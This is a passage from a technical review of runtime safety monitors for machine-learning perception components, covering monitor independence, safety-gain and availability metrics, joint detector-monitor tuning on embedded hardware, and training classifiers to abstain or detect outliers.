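A strict joint requirement allows very few shared failures. If one hazard in a hundred has a cause that also disables the monitor, coverage can't exceed 99 per cent. With 10⁻⁴ hazards an hour, the car then has at least 10⁻⁶ accidents an hour, ten times the limit, however well the monitor handles the other hazards. Accordingly, one design principle that Kaakai and Raffi report from a group of large French companies is that the monitor and the component must have no dangerous failure mode in common.

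Separate sensors are the most thorough way to follow this principle. Mobileye develops one driving system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, each able to drive the car by itself. Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* quotes its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, who compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. But both phones lose their connection when the mobile network fails, and fog can likewise impair a camera and a lidar together. Drago and colleagues allow for such cases by assigning part of the failure rate to causes that disable several complex parts at once. In one of their designs, these parts include the main driving system, the monitor and the fallback.

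The argument against making a monitor fully independent of the component is that the monitor's designers need to know where the component fails. Ferreira and colleagues consider input monitors effective if the component is reliably correct within its intended conditions. Otherwise they favour monitors tailored to the component, since these are more likely to reflect its actual strengths and weaknesses.

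An experiment by Guérin and colleagues gives an idea of how much such knowledge can help. They used a monitor that records the range of a network's internal values on the training images and rejects any input that produces values outside it. They then left out the training images that the network had misclassified, which for one network were 127 of 50,000. This narrowed the recorded range, and across 54 tests the monitor caught an average of 77 per cent of errors instead of 75, with almost no loss of precision. The gain is small but statistically clear, and a team without access to the network could not have achieved it because it would not have known which images to leave out.

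The two sides are partly talking about different stages, since a team can study the component's failures during development and still build a monitor that uses only its own sensor in operation. For example, the designers of a lidar monitor might test it mainly on situations in which the camera network fails. The monitor is then designed around the component's specific failures without sharing its data or software. But this requires cooperation from the component's supplier, and if both teams rely on the same test situations, they may overlook the same things.

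### A monitor learned from degraded images

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, use knowledge of this kind while leaving the component untouched. Their method is sequential, since the component is finished before work on the monitor begins. It has seven steps:

1. Identify what could degrade the input, such as haze or blur.
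2. Apply each combination of degradations to a set of clean images.
3. Measure the component's accuracy on each degraded set.
4. Label each set according to whether that accuracy is acceptable.
5. Divide the labelled images into training and test data.
6. Train a second network to recognise the labels from the images.
7. Test this network as a monitor.

They tried the method on a network that reads German speed-limit signs with 98 per cent accuracy. They combined five levels of haze with five of blur to make 25 degraded sets from 4,110 images. The network stayed above 70 per cent accuracy on 15 sets, and in those conditions the car would drive normally. It scored between 40 and 70 per cent on seven sets, where the car would slow down, and below 40 per cent on the other three, where the car would stop or hand over to a human. The monitor chose the right label for 92 per cent of test images.

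That result is less impressive than it seems. A monitor that always chose normal driving would score 60 per cent, because 15 of the 25 sets have that label. Vardal and colleagues also shuffled the images before dividing them, so versions of the same photograph could end up in both training and test data. Each label describes a whole set, so the monitor recognises risky conditions rather than individual errors. In a set with 75 per cent accuracy, it should choose normal driving even for the quarter of images that the component gets wrong.

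The choice of thresholds matters as much as the monitor's accuracy. Vardal and colleagues say that thresholds should come from the system's safety analysis, but the thresholds of 70 and 40 per cent are only illustrative. They also warn that too many false alarms could lead people to ignore the monitor or switch it off. Because the labels record one network's accuracy, whenever engineers retrain the component they have to measure its accuracy again and may have to retrain the monitor.

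### Three measures on one scale

To compare pairs of component and monitor, engineers need measures that include both parts. Guerin and colleagues define safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost as averages over the situations a system meets:

- safety gain = safety of the pair − safety of the component alone
- residual hazard = safety with a perfect component − safety of the pair
- availability cost = performance of the component alone − performance of the pair

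In the simplest version, every wrong output counts as one hazard and every rejected correct output as one unit of lost performance. Safety gain is then the share of all inputs on which the component is wrong and the monitor rejects the output. Residual hazard is the share on which the component is wrong and the monitor accepts the output. Availability cost is the share on which the component is right and the monitor rejects the output. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the component's error rate. The monitor's coverage is safety gain divided by that error rate.

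Suppose a team tests three pairs on 1,000 images and wants a residual hazard of at most 2 per cent and an availability cost of at most 5 per cent.

| | Original component, sensitive monitor | Original component, less sensitive monitor | Better component, less sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the component | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Errors the monitor catches | 85 | 60 | 22 |
| Correct outputs the monitor rejects | 120 | 30 | 30 |
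| Safety gain | 8.5% | 6.0% | 2.2% |
| Residual hazard | 1.5% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| Availability cost | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Only the pair with the better component meets both limits, although its monitor has the lowest safety gain and coverage. A team that judged monitors by safety gain alone would have chosen the pair with the worst availability.

The results also depend on what counts as a hazard. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose camera network looks for pedestrians, one of whom steps out from between parked cars. They repeated the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and sensor faults. When hazards were counted as detection errors in single images, the monitor had a safety gain of 18.7 per cent and an availability cost of 6.5 per cent. When they were counted as accidents, it prevented only half of the crashes and eliminated 80 per cent of the driving time.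 The 80 per cent figure probably overstates the loss for a real car, because any alarm ended the simulated trip. However, the 6.5 per cent figure leaves out what happens after an alarm.

Safety gain can be negative. In another of their examples, a drone looks for a place to make an emergency landing. If the monitor rejects a safe place and there is no other, the drone switches off its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is.

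Other researchers have adopted the measures, for instance to evaluate a monitor for driving perception in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025).

### Three monitors for one runway detector

The measures make it possible to compare monitors with different tasks on the same component. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues did this in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) for YOLOv5-n, a small object detector that locates the runway in images taken during landing. They trained and tuned it on 7,868 synthetic images of 27 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways, which avoided the overlap possible in the road-sign experiment. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there.

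The first monitor uses position and attitude data to check whether the aircraft is inside the approved approach cone. The image monitor compares each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edge detail with those of the training images. The internal monitor checks whether values in the detector's last layer before the output lie within the ranges recorded for correct detections.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of alarms that were justified |
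|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Approach cone | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the three monitors complement each other. Together, the monitors catch 48 per cent of errors, compared with 20 to 23 per cent for each alone. That is close to the 51 per cent expected if they caught errors independently. But the last column, calculated from the paper's results, shows that two of the monitors are poor at distinguishing errors from correct detections. The detector is wrong on 20 per cent of images, so if a monitor rejected images at random, 20 per cent of its alarms would be justified. The approach-cone and image monitors do hardly better than that. Only the monitor with access to the detector's internal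 values does clearly better, which supports the argument for access.

A second test supports the opposite choice. Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise or excessive brightness to the images, in 15 combinations of type and severity. Under the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images. The internal monitor caught only 6 per cent of these errors, because the noise distorted the values it relies on. The image monitor caught them all, but only by rejecting every image, including the 18.4 per cent that the detector got right. Rejecting every image is acceptable if such noise is rare and the aircraft can land without the camera. In light fog, the image monitor caught 37 per cent of errors and wrongly rejected 31 per cent of all images.

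These figures do not fit directly into the hourly accident formula, because the study treats each image separately and a landing involves many. Kaakai and Raffi note that a single wrong output rarely causes an accident in a well-designed system, and that persistent errors are the greater concern. Even so, Dario and colleagues judge the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use. The three monitors together already reject 39 per cent of the detector's correct results, so stricter thresholds would leave the system of little use. Reducing the residual hazard much further would require better monitors, or a detector that makes fewer errors or errors that are easier to recognise.

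## Choosing the settings of detector and monitor together on shared hardware

In the braking car from the first section, the obstacle detector and its monitor compete for time on one processor. Yuhas and Easwaran search for the detector and monitor settings that minimize the car's risk without increasing the processor's load.

### How a monitor makes the detector late

Suppose an image arrives every 250 milliseconds and the obstacle detector needs between 180 and 230 milliseconds to process it. On its own, the detector always finishes in time. If a monitor runs first and takes 40 milliseconds, the detector has only 210 left and misses its deadline on the slowest images. In Yuhas and Easwaran's design, the car then discards the unfinished work and takes no action.

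The images that take longest to process may be the worst ones to lose. The detector, YOLOv7-tiny, proposes many overlapping boxes around possible objects and then selects the best. Selection takes longer when there are more boxes, so an image of a crowded street probably takes longer than one of an empty street.

The effect also occurs on a physical machine. In *Demo Abstract*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022) drove a small robot through a model town. The object detector took 163 milliseconds on average when it ran alone. It took far longer when it shared the processor with a monitor and a lane-following program, probably because the processor was almost fully loaded and the 2 GB of memory was full. The monitor responded within 800 milliseconds, soon enough to stop the slow robot, but a car at 50 km/h would travel 11 metres in that time.

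An accuracy test doesn't reveal such delays. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran an image classifier on the main processor of a small computer while other programs competed for it. The classifier's outputs did not change, but its average running time rose from 14.5 to 104 milliseconds. At least a quarter of the results missed the 100-millisecond deadline.

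### One score for missed hazards and needless braking

Yuhas and Easwaran define risk as the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by its severity, summed over all kinds. Their car can fail in two ways:

risk = 3 × P(missed hazard) + 1 × P(needless braking)

Both probabilities are per image. A missed hazard gets a severity of 3 because it can end in a head-on collision, and needless braking gets 1 because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. A hazard here means any vehicle or pedestrian in the image, even one outside the car's path, which makes the task simpler than real emergency braking.

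To find the two probabilities, they use fault trees, which start from a failure and work backwards to the combinations of events that cause it. For the pair, the trees are:

- missed hazard = the monitor raises no alarm or is late, AND the detector overlooks the obstacle or is late while an obstacle is present
- needless braking = no obstacle is present, AND the monitor raises an alarm or the detector reports an obstacle

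The first tree gives

P(missed hazard) = P(detector overlooks obstacle) × P(no alarm, if detector is on time) + P(obstacle present and detector late) × P(no alarm, if detector is late)

Cases where the monitor is late count as "no alarm". The printed paper omits a weighting by the probability that the detector is late, so anyone reproducing the scores should check the public code.

For example, suppose 400 of 1,000 images contain an obstacle. The detector alone fails on 70 of them and brakes needlessly on 30 of the 600 empty images, so its risk is 3 × 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.24. Adding a monitor makes the detector late on 20 more images with obstacles, but the monitor's alarms cover 60 of the resulting 90 failures. If the monitor also adds 40 cases of needless braking, the risk falls to 3 × 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.16. If it adds 200, the risk rises to 0.32, which is worse than using no monitor.

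The search's only constraint is that average utilisation, the share of each period in which the graphics processor is busy, must not exceed that of the best detector without a monitor. The pair can then replace that detector without taking time from the car's other programs. But an average can hide rare delays. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a collision-avoidance module in the driving system UniAD that runs only under certain conditions. The module causes large delays in a few critical frames, which can cancel its benefit.

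### The search, step by step

The car shrinks each image before giving it to the detector and the monitor, and Yuhas and Easwaran vary the size used for each (64 to 480 pixels a side for the detector, 8 to 224 for the monitor). Larger images contain more detail but take longer to process. They also compare two types of monitor, both based on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. A reconstruction monitor compares the reconstructed image with the original and treats a large difference as a sign of an unfamiliar image. A β-VAE monitor saves time by running only the compressing half of the network, and checks one or more of the numbers.

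The procedure has eight steps:

1. Train the detector alone with different image sizes, find the version with the lowest risk, and record its utilisation as the limit.
2. Divide the possible settings into four regions, by large or small images for each network, so that the search is less likely to settle on a solution that is best only among its neighbours.
3. Pick five starting combinations in each region. Train a detector and a monitor for each combination.
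4. Run each pair on test images and measure its errors, late results and utilisation.
5. Try all values of the two alarm thresholds and keep the values with the lowest risk. This takes little time because the networks' confidence scores for each image are already on file.
6. Record the risk. If the pair exceeds the utilisation limit, record an arbitrarily high value instead, to steer the search elsewhere.
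7. Fit a surrogate model to the recorded values. This is a statistical model that estimates the risk of untried settings and the uncertainty of each estimate.
8. In each region, choose the settings with the largest expected improvement, train a new pair, and repeat from step 4 until the risk stops falling.

The method is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which suits problems where each trial takes a lot of time or computation and its result is partly random. Training the same network twice gives different weights, and therefore a different risk. In three-quarters of 100 runs, the search found the lowest-risk solution within 30 iterations, faster than a grid search.

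The method chooses only the settings of the detector and monitor, and each network's weights are trained in the ordinary way, without influence from the other. The grid has 14 detector sizes, 28 monitor sizes and two monitor types, which make 784 pairs. Because the networks are trained independently and the grid is small, a team could train all 70 networks (14 detectors and 56 monitors) once and then measure every pair without further training. The surrogate model becomes more useful when there are more settings, or when changing one network requires retraining the other.

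### The result on a small processor

For the case study, Yuhas and Easwaran recorded 100 short clips in one town of the CARLA driving simulator, 50,000 images in all, and added ten levels of artificial rain. They trained both networks on images with at most 10 per cent rain, the level above which the detector's performance began to decline, and counted heavier rain as unfamiliar.

The networks ran on a Jetson Nano, a small, inexpensive computer whose graphics processor could run only one at a time. The monitor always ran first because the detector would otherwise have occupied the processor for nearly the whole period.

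| | Detector alone, 250 ms | Pair, 250 ms | Pair, 333 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk found | 0.6337 | 0.2104 | 0.2735 |
| Detector image size | 192 × 192 | 160 × 160 | 384 × 384 |
| Detector threshold | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Monitor image size | – | 64 × 64 | 16 × 16 |
| Monitor threshold | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Average utilisation | 92.5% | 92.3% | 66.5% |

With a 250-millisecond deadline, the detector and monitor together had a third of the risk of the detector alone, without using more of the processor's time. The best detector for the pair used 31 per cent fewer pixels than the best detector on its own and reported obstacles at a lower confidence. A β-VAE monitor was the best choice in every experiment because the reconstruction monitor missed too many deadlines. With a 200-millisecond deadline, or five images a second, no pair was feasible on this hardware.

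Yuhas and Easwaran report a risk reduction of "42.3%", but this figure is the absolute difference between the two scores, 0.6337 − 0.2104 = 0.4233. The relative reduction is 0.4233 ÷ 0.6337, or about 67 per cent.

Part of that reduction may come from how late results are counted. In the printed formulas, a late result from the detector alone always counts as a missed hazard, even on an empty road. A late result from the detector and monitor pair counts as one only if an obstacle is present. Each percentage point of late results on empty roads therefore adds 0.03 to the risk of the detector alone and nothing to that of the pair. The paper does not give the number of late results, so the size of this effect is unknown.

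The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the settings together, because only one of the systems has a monitor. A team following the usual sequence would have kept the 192-pixel detector, which already uses 231 of the 250 milliseconds on average. Adding any monitor would exceed the utilisation limit by definition. A more informative comparison would give each network a fixed share of the time, have separate teams tune them for accuracy, and then measure the risk of the combined system.

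The search found a higher minimum risk with a deadline of 333 milliseconds (0.2735) than with one of 250 (0.2104). This is surprising, because the settings that gave 0.2104 would also meet the longer deadline, with fewer late results. Yuhas and Easwaran call the two results "on par" and conclude that the networks' accuracy, rather than time, now limits the risk. The gap may also reflect randomness in training and in the search, in which case differences of 0.06 between designs mean little.

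Even with the best pair of detector and monitor, a car would drive poorly because it would often brake needlessly. Yuhas and Easwaran say that needless braking accounts for most of the pair's remaining risk, so it must occur on between 10.5 and 21 per cent of the test images. At four images a second, that is one needless emergency stop every one to two and a half seconds. Most of the images show heavy rain, though, and the rate in dry weather could be much lower.

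### When the two networks' errors are related

The risk formulas treat the errors of the separately trained networks as independent when both finish on time. But the two networks receive the same image, so heavy rain can both hide a pedestrian from the detector and set off the monitor. A monitor for unfamiliar images is useful only because its alarms are correlated with the detector's errors in this way.

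Suppose the car meets 500 obstacles in rain and 500 in dry weather. The detector misses 100 in rain and 10 in dry weather, while the monitor raises an alarm on 90 per cent of the rainy images and 2 per cent of the dry ones. The detector then misses about 20 obstacles without the monitor raising an alarm. If the errors were independent, the monitor's average alarm rate of 46 per cent would leave about 59 such obstacles. The covariance in Popov and Strigini's formula lowers the number in this example, but with other kinds of images it could just as well raise it.

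Under this assumption, the formulas use only the monitor's total alarm rate, not whether the images that set it off were really unfamiliar. A device that raised alarms at random, as often and as quickly as the monitor, would therefore get the same score. The risk also changes linearly with the alarm rate, so apart from timing, the best monitor would either never raise an alarm or always raise one.

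A car that braked on every image would miss no hazards, and its risk would equal the share of images without an obstacle. Yuhas and Easwaran report neither this share nor the monitor's alarm rate, so it is unclear how much better their detector and monitor perform than braking on every image.

Engineers can easily fix this problem by counting the test images on which both networks fail instead of multiplying two averages. The threshold sweep already requires both networks' scores for every test image, and the search would not need to change.

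Yuhas and Easwaran also treat successive images as independent. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because rain lasts longer than a quarter of a second and braking changes what the camera records next.

### Test images that match the road

The chosen settings are best only for the mix of images in the test. Eight of the ten rain levels counted as unfamiliar, so a monitor that recognises rain was needed far more often than it would be in most climates. In a dry region, using the monitor's processing time to give the detector a larger image might be better. Engineers can correct for this by weighting each rain level by how often it occurs where the car will drive.

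Weights can't correct for conditions missing from the test. Rain was the only unfamiliar condition tested, and Yuhas and Easwaran built the β-VAE monitor around the number that responded best to rain. The monitor's score may therefore indicate little about how it would react to fog or an overturned truck.

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of test can matter. The software tunes monitors for a network that is already finished, and the paper compares 19 of them on a network that reads handwritten digits. One monitor, GradNorm, had the highest AUROC on images with added noise, at 89 per cent, so an automatic search that used only noisy images would have chosen it. But on images with inverted colours its AUROC was 0, meaning it rated the altered images as more familiar than the normal ones.

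Yuhas and Easwaran describe no final test on new images after the search. Because the scores are partly random, the lowest of many is probably somewhat too low. This effect may be larger for the pair, since its search covered more combinations than the search for the detector alone. Testing the winning pair once on new images would show how much of the improvement remains, and training it several times with the same settings would show how much depends on chance.

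### Reducing the competition for the processor

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the joint search. Later work from the same research group shrinks the monitor instead. In *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024) removed layers and weights from a monitor and stored the remaining weights at lower precision. This reduced its running time by 20 per cent on a graphics processor and 28 per cent on a main processor, while its AUROC stayed within 5 per cent of the original. The method needs examples of unfamiliar images during design, so it too depends on engineers correctly guessing what the car will encounter.

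Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025), in *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, trained a smaller monitor to imitate a larger one. With half the neurons in each layer, the smaller monitor ran in 54 milliseconds instead of 132, but its AUROC for recognising unfamiliar rain was about 86 per cent instead of 97. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the detector could do with the 78 milliseconds saved, which neither study measured. Designers could use the risk score from the joint search to find out.

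They ran the monitor on the main processor, because another network may need the graphics processor. *EvoEye* (2026) takes this approach further, describing a driving monitor with only about 35,000 parameters that runs in milliseconds without a graphics processor. This keeps the monitor from competing with the detector for the graphics processor, but Swami's experiment shows that other programs can slow down a network on the main processor too.

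Newer hardware also lets two networks run on one graphics processor at the same time. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) tests Green Contexts, which reserve some of the processor's computing units for each program. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a successor to the computer in the braking study, reserving half the units for a small image classifier reduced the rate it could reliably sustain from 127 to 70 images a second. The two programs still disturbed each other, apparently because running both pushed the computer to its power limit and the processor slowed to about half its normal speed. On the more powerful Orin AGX the separation was almost complete, although the programs still shared memory. A joint search on such a computer could also choose how many units each network gets, provided that engineers measure the timing with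 both networks running.

Scheduling software can also protect the more important deadlines. *DARIS* (2025) gives neural networks two levels of priority and tries to minimise missed deadlines, but does not guarantee that every deadline is met. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026) guarantees the deadlines of selected tasks with a design that resembles Simplex. A learned scheduler proposes what to run next, and a quick test checks whether all the guaranteed tasks can still finish on time. If the test can't confirm this, the system switches to a schedule that engineers have already certified. A car's designers could guarantee the monitor's deadline in this way, but they would still have to include the detector's late results in the combined risk of detector and monitor.

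## Training the component so that its errors are easier to detect

The joint search in the braking car chose image sizes and alarm thresholds but did not change how either network was trained. Engineers can also train the component so that a monitor can more easily tell its errors from its correct outputs. The component can learn to abstain, to lower its confidence on unfamiliar inputs, to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones in its internal features, or to specialise in situations that the fallback handles badly. Each of these can make the component less accurate, so the team needs to know when easier error detection justifies the lost accuracy.

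### When a less accurate classifier makes a better pair

Suppose a team tests two pedestrian classifiers on 1,000 images. The accurate classifier makes 50 errors, and the monitorable one, which was trained to make its errors easier to detect, makes 70. A monitor ranks each classifier's outputs by how doubtful they look and rejects the most doubtful. The monitorable classifier's errors are more often near the top of this ranking. Percentages in the table are shares of the outputs that the monitor accepts.

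| Acceptance rate | Accurate classifier: errors rejected | Errors accepted | Monitorable classifier: errors rejected | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50 (5.0%) | 0 | 70 (7.0%) |
| 98% | 8 | 42 (4.3%) | 18 | 52 (5.3%) |
| 95% | 14 | 36 (3.8%) | 38 | 32 (3.4%) |
| 90% | 20 | 30 (3.3%) | 55 | 15 (1.7%) |

At an acceptance rate of 90 per cent, the monitorable classifier leaves half as many errors. It also delivers more correct outputs, 885 instead of 870, because the monitor wastes fewer rejections on them. At 98 per cent the accurate classifier is still better. The general relation is

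error rate among accepted outputs = (e − q × (1 − a)) ÷ a

where e is the classifier's error rate on all images, a is the acceptance rate and q is the share of rejected outputs that are wrong. If training raises e by 2 percentage points, q must rise by 2% ÷ (1 − a) to compensate. At 90 per cent acceptance that is 20 points, from 20 to 40 per cent, and the monitorable classifier reaches 55. At 98 per cent acceptance q would have to rise by 100 points, which is impossible.

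*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares selective classifiers with the corresponding upper limit. With a perfect ranking, all accepted outputs are correct as long as the acceptance rate does not exceed the classifier's accuracy. Above that rate, the best possible accuracy on accepted outputs is the classifier's overall accuracy divided by the acceptance rate. At 98 per cent acceptance, the monitorable classifier could reach at most 0.93 ÷ 0.98, or 94.9 per cent, while the accurate one achieves 95.7 per cent even with a mediocre ranking.

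In most experiments, the monitor accepts between 70 and 95 per cent of the component's outputs. A car needs a far higher acceptance rate unless its fallback is milder than braking. At that rate the monitor can reject very few outputs, so better monitoring can make up for little of the component's lost accuracy.

### Learning when to abstain

The most direct method trains the decision to answer along with the answer itself. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection* (2016), train two functions at once. The sign of h(x) gives the predicted class for the input x, and r(x) decides whether to answer. For each training example the loss is

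- 1 if r(x) is positive and h(x) has the wrong sign
- c if r(x) is zero or negative, whatever h(x) is
- 0 if r(x) is positive and h(x) has the right sign

The constant c is the penalty for abstaining relative to the penalty for an error. If c is 0.1, abstaining is better than predicting whenever the probability of an error exceeds 10 per cent. If c were 0, the best policy would be to abstain on every input, and if c were above 0.5, a random guess between the two classes would be at least as good as abstaining.

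If the classifier gave the exact probability of each class, a threshold on its confidence would be enough and r would be unnecessary. But real classifiers come from a limited family of functions. Cortes and colleagues give the example of a classifier that splits a line at a point θ and is more confident the farther an input is from θ. A confidence threshold can then reject only a band around θ. If the unreliable inputs all lie far to the left, the classifier is most confident where it should abstain, but a separate function r can reject that region.

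This loss jumps between fixed values, which makes it computationally hard to minimise. Cortes and colleagues therefore replace it with a convex upper bound:

max{1 + ½(r(x) − y·h(x)), c(1 − r(x) ÷ (1 − 2c)), 0}

Here y is the true class, +1 or −1. The first term penalises a confident decision to answer when the prediction is wrong, and the second penalises abstention. They proved that minimising the bound gives the same decisions as minimising the original loss if h and r can be any functions.

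Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, carried the idea over to deep networks. Their network has a shared body and three outputs: the prediction f, an acceptance value g between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary prediction for use in training only. Instead of a cost of abstention, the engineer chooses a target acceptance rate a. The training objective is

loss = α × [Σ gᵢℓᵢ ÷ Σ gᵢ + λ × max(0, a − mean g)²] + (1 − α) × auxiliary loss

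For training image i, ℓᵢ is the prediction loss and gᵢ is the acceptance value, so the fraction is the average loss on the images the network accepts. The next term penalises accepting too few. With λ = 32, a target of 90 per cent and an average g of 80 per cent, it adds 32 × 0.1² = 0.32. Without this term, the network could achieve a low loss by accepting only the easiest images. The auxiliary loss covers all images equally, and α, which was 0.5 in the experiments, sets the balance between this loss and the other terms. Without the auxiliary output, the network would concentrate on a subset of the images before it had learned useful features, and tend to overfit to the wrong images.

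On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 2.43 per cent when it accepted 90 per cent of the images, compared with 2.89 per cent for an ordinary network with a confidence threshold. At 70 per cent acceptance, the rates were 0.32 and 0.42 per cent, or about 22 and 29 errors among the 7,000 accepted test images.

The acceptance rate also needs checking on new images. SelectiveNet networks with a target of 75 per cent accepted 80 per cent of the test images, and a confidence threshold chosen on the training images accepted only 64 per cent. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct this by setting the threshold on a separate set of images, which need no labels. With 10,000 such images, there is 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the target. This bound holds only while the mix of images stays the same, so in fog the car may abstain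 much more often, or not often enough.

### Whether the abstention output is responsible for the gain

SelectiveNet changes both the classifier and the way it abstains. To separate the two effects, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, kept the trained networks but ranked images by the networks' class probabilities instead of their abstention outputs. They concluded that the earlier gains came from training a classifier that generalises better, not from the learned selection mechanisms.

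Later comparisons of image classifiers mostly agree. On one data set, with 90 per cent of inputs accepted, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) gives error rates of 6.4 per cent for an ordinary network with a confidence threshold and 7.1 per cent for SelectiveNet. Each figure is uncertain by about half a percentage point, so the two perform about equally well. A classifier may not need retraining even if its confidence scores do not separate its errors well from its correct answers. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to fix a broken confidence estimator*, corrected this problem by calculating a different score from the trained network's outputs.

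Rabanser and Papernot point out that calibration which preserves the order of the scores cannot help the monitor, because it still rejects the same images at a given acceptance rate. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a method that relabels uncertain examples during training improved the ranking slightly. Averaging five separately trained networks improved it most, but this needs about five times the computation, which the braking car's processor could not provide. On distorted images and on tissue scans from a different hospital, the ranking fell further short of perfect.

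Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, tested TruthRL, which trains language models by rewarding a correct answer with 1, an abstention with 0 and an error with −1. They compared it with the original model plus an external confidence score, for three models and three sets of factual questions, with both approaches answering the same share of questions. The original model would have got 84.6 per cent of the questions withheld by the best external score wrong, and 84.3 per cent of those withheld by TruthRL. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, with a net gain of about five correct answers per hundred questions answered.

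Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and fitted a separate monitor to their internal values. Compared with TruthRL, this lowered the mean error rate by 1.5 percentage points, although it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence less informative, but refitting the monitor largely restored the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A team can therefore train the component first and still get a good monitor if it refits the monitor afterwards.

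Predicting numbers may be different from classification. Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, trained networks to estimate a value, give an interval around it and decide whether to answer. When they trained the decision on a frozen network, results were worse on 15 of 18 data sets, by a median of 5.6 per cent and by up to 54 per cent. A likely reason for the difference is that an ordinary classifier already outputs a probability for each class, while an interval's width is a poor indicator of whether the interval is wrong. Narrow intervals were more likely to miss the true value, and width had an AUROC of only 38 per cent for recognising misses, compared with 79 per cent for the learned decision.

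However, the 18 data sets are tables of numbers. When the task was to estimate age from face photographs, the learned rejection decision closed only 8 per cent of the gap between rejecting predictions with wide intervals and rejecting perfectly. It is therefore uncertain whether a camera network that estimates distances would benefit as much.

Rubi and Katz also found that when the jointly trained network had to make a prediction for every input, its typical error was a median of 4.4 per cent higher than that of an ordinary network. The extra outputs alone raised the error by 0.6 per cent, and most of the remaining increase came from concentrating training on the inputs the network would accept. A car that cannot abstain, for example because its fallback has failed, is subject to the full increase.

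Learned abstention needs no examples of outliers, but its training therefore does not prepare it for them. To measure what learned abstention adds, a team can keep the trained classifier fixed and compare the learned decision with a simple confidence threshold at the same acceptance rate. The team should also test the classifier with abstention switched off, and repeat both tests under conditions missing from the training data.

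### Training on example outliers

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, note that ordinary training gives networks no reason to lower their confidence on novel inputs. A classifier that has only ever seen cars, lorries and pedestrians can be certain that a horse is a lorry. Outlier training, often called outlier exposure, adds images from outside the known classes and penalises confident answers to them:

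loss = classification loss on familiar images + w × outlier loss

outlier loss = −(1 ÷ K) × Σ log pₖ(x)

K is the number of classes, pₖ(x) is the probability the network gives to class k for the outlier x, and the sum runs over all classes. The weight w sets how much the outliers count. The outlier loss is lowest when all classes get the same probability. With ten classes, an outlier that gets 91 per cent for one class and 1 per cent for each of the others has a loss of 4.15. If every class gets 10 per cent, the loss is 2.30. A monitor that rejects outputs below 70 per cent confidence would accept the first output and reject the second.

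The monitor can still be a single comparison, which takes almost no computing time. How much accuracy the network loses depends on how closely the outliers resemble images the component must handle. If the team uses foggy streets as outliers, the network learns to be unsure about fog, including light fog in which it could recognise a pedestrian. It may then misclassify more images, or give correct answers with too little confidence to be accepted. A large w makes both more likely. Outliers that look nothing like a street are less likely to cause these problems, but the network may then learn to recognise only obvious outliers.

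For a safety case, the greater difficulty is that the network has learned only from outliers that somebody chose. Low confidence on rain and snow does not guarantee low confidence on an overturned truck. When Azeem and colleagues compared monitors for an already trained network, using the network's confidence alone gave an AUROC between 46 and 62 per cent on noise, raised contrast, inversion and rotation, which is hardly better than guessing. Outlier training could improve these figures for the distortions it includes, but a test on the same distortions would then greatly overstate how well the monitor detects others.

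The remedy is to leave one kind of outlier out of training at a time. For example, the team trains the component with rain, snow and unfamiliar objects, tests it on fog, and then repeats the process for each of the other kinds. The worst result matters more than the average, because nobody knows which kind will appear on the road. Azeem and colleagues' classification of outliers can help the team choose what to leave out. It distinguishes between distorted versions of familiar images, images of unseen objects in a familiar setting, and images of an entirely different setting. Leaving out a whole category is a harder test than leaving out one type of noise while training on another.

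A method that recognises outliers may still miss errors on familiar images, so Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, test on a mixture of both kinds of image. The car's team would likewise count accepted outliers together with accepted errors on ordinary streets, using its intended acceptance rate and a realistic share of outliers.

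### Box and activation-pattern monitors

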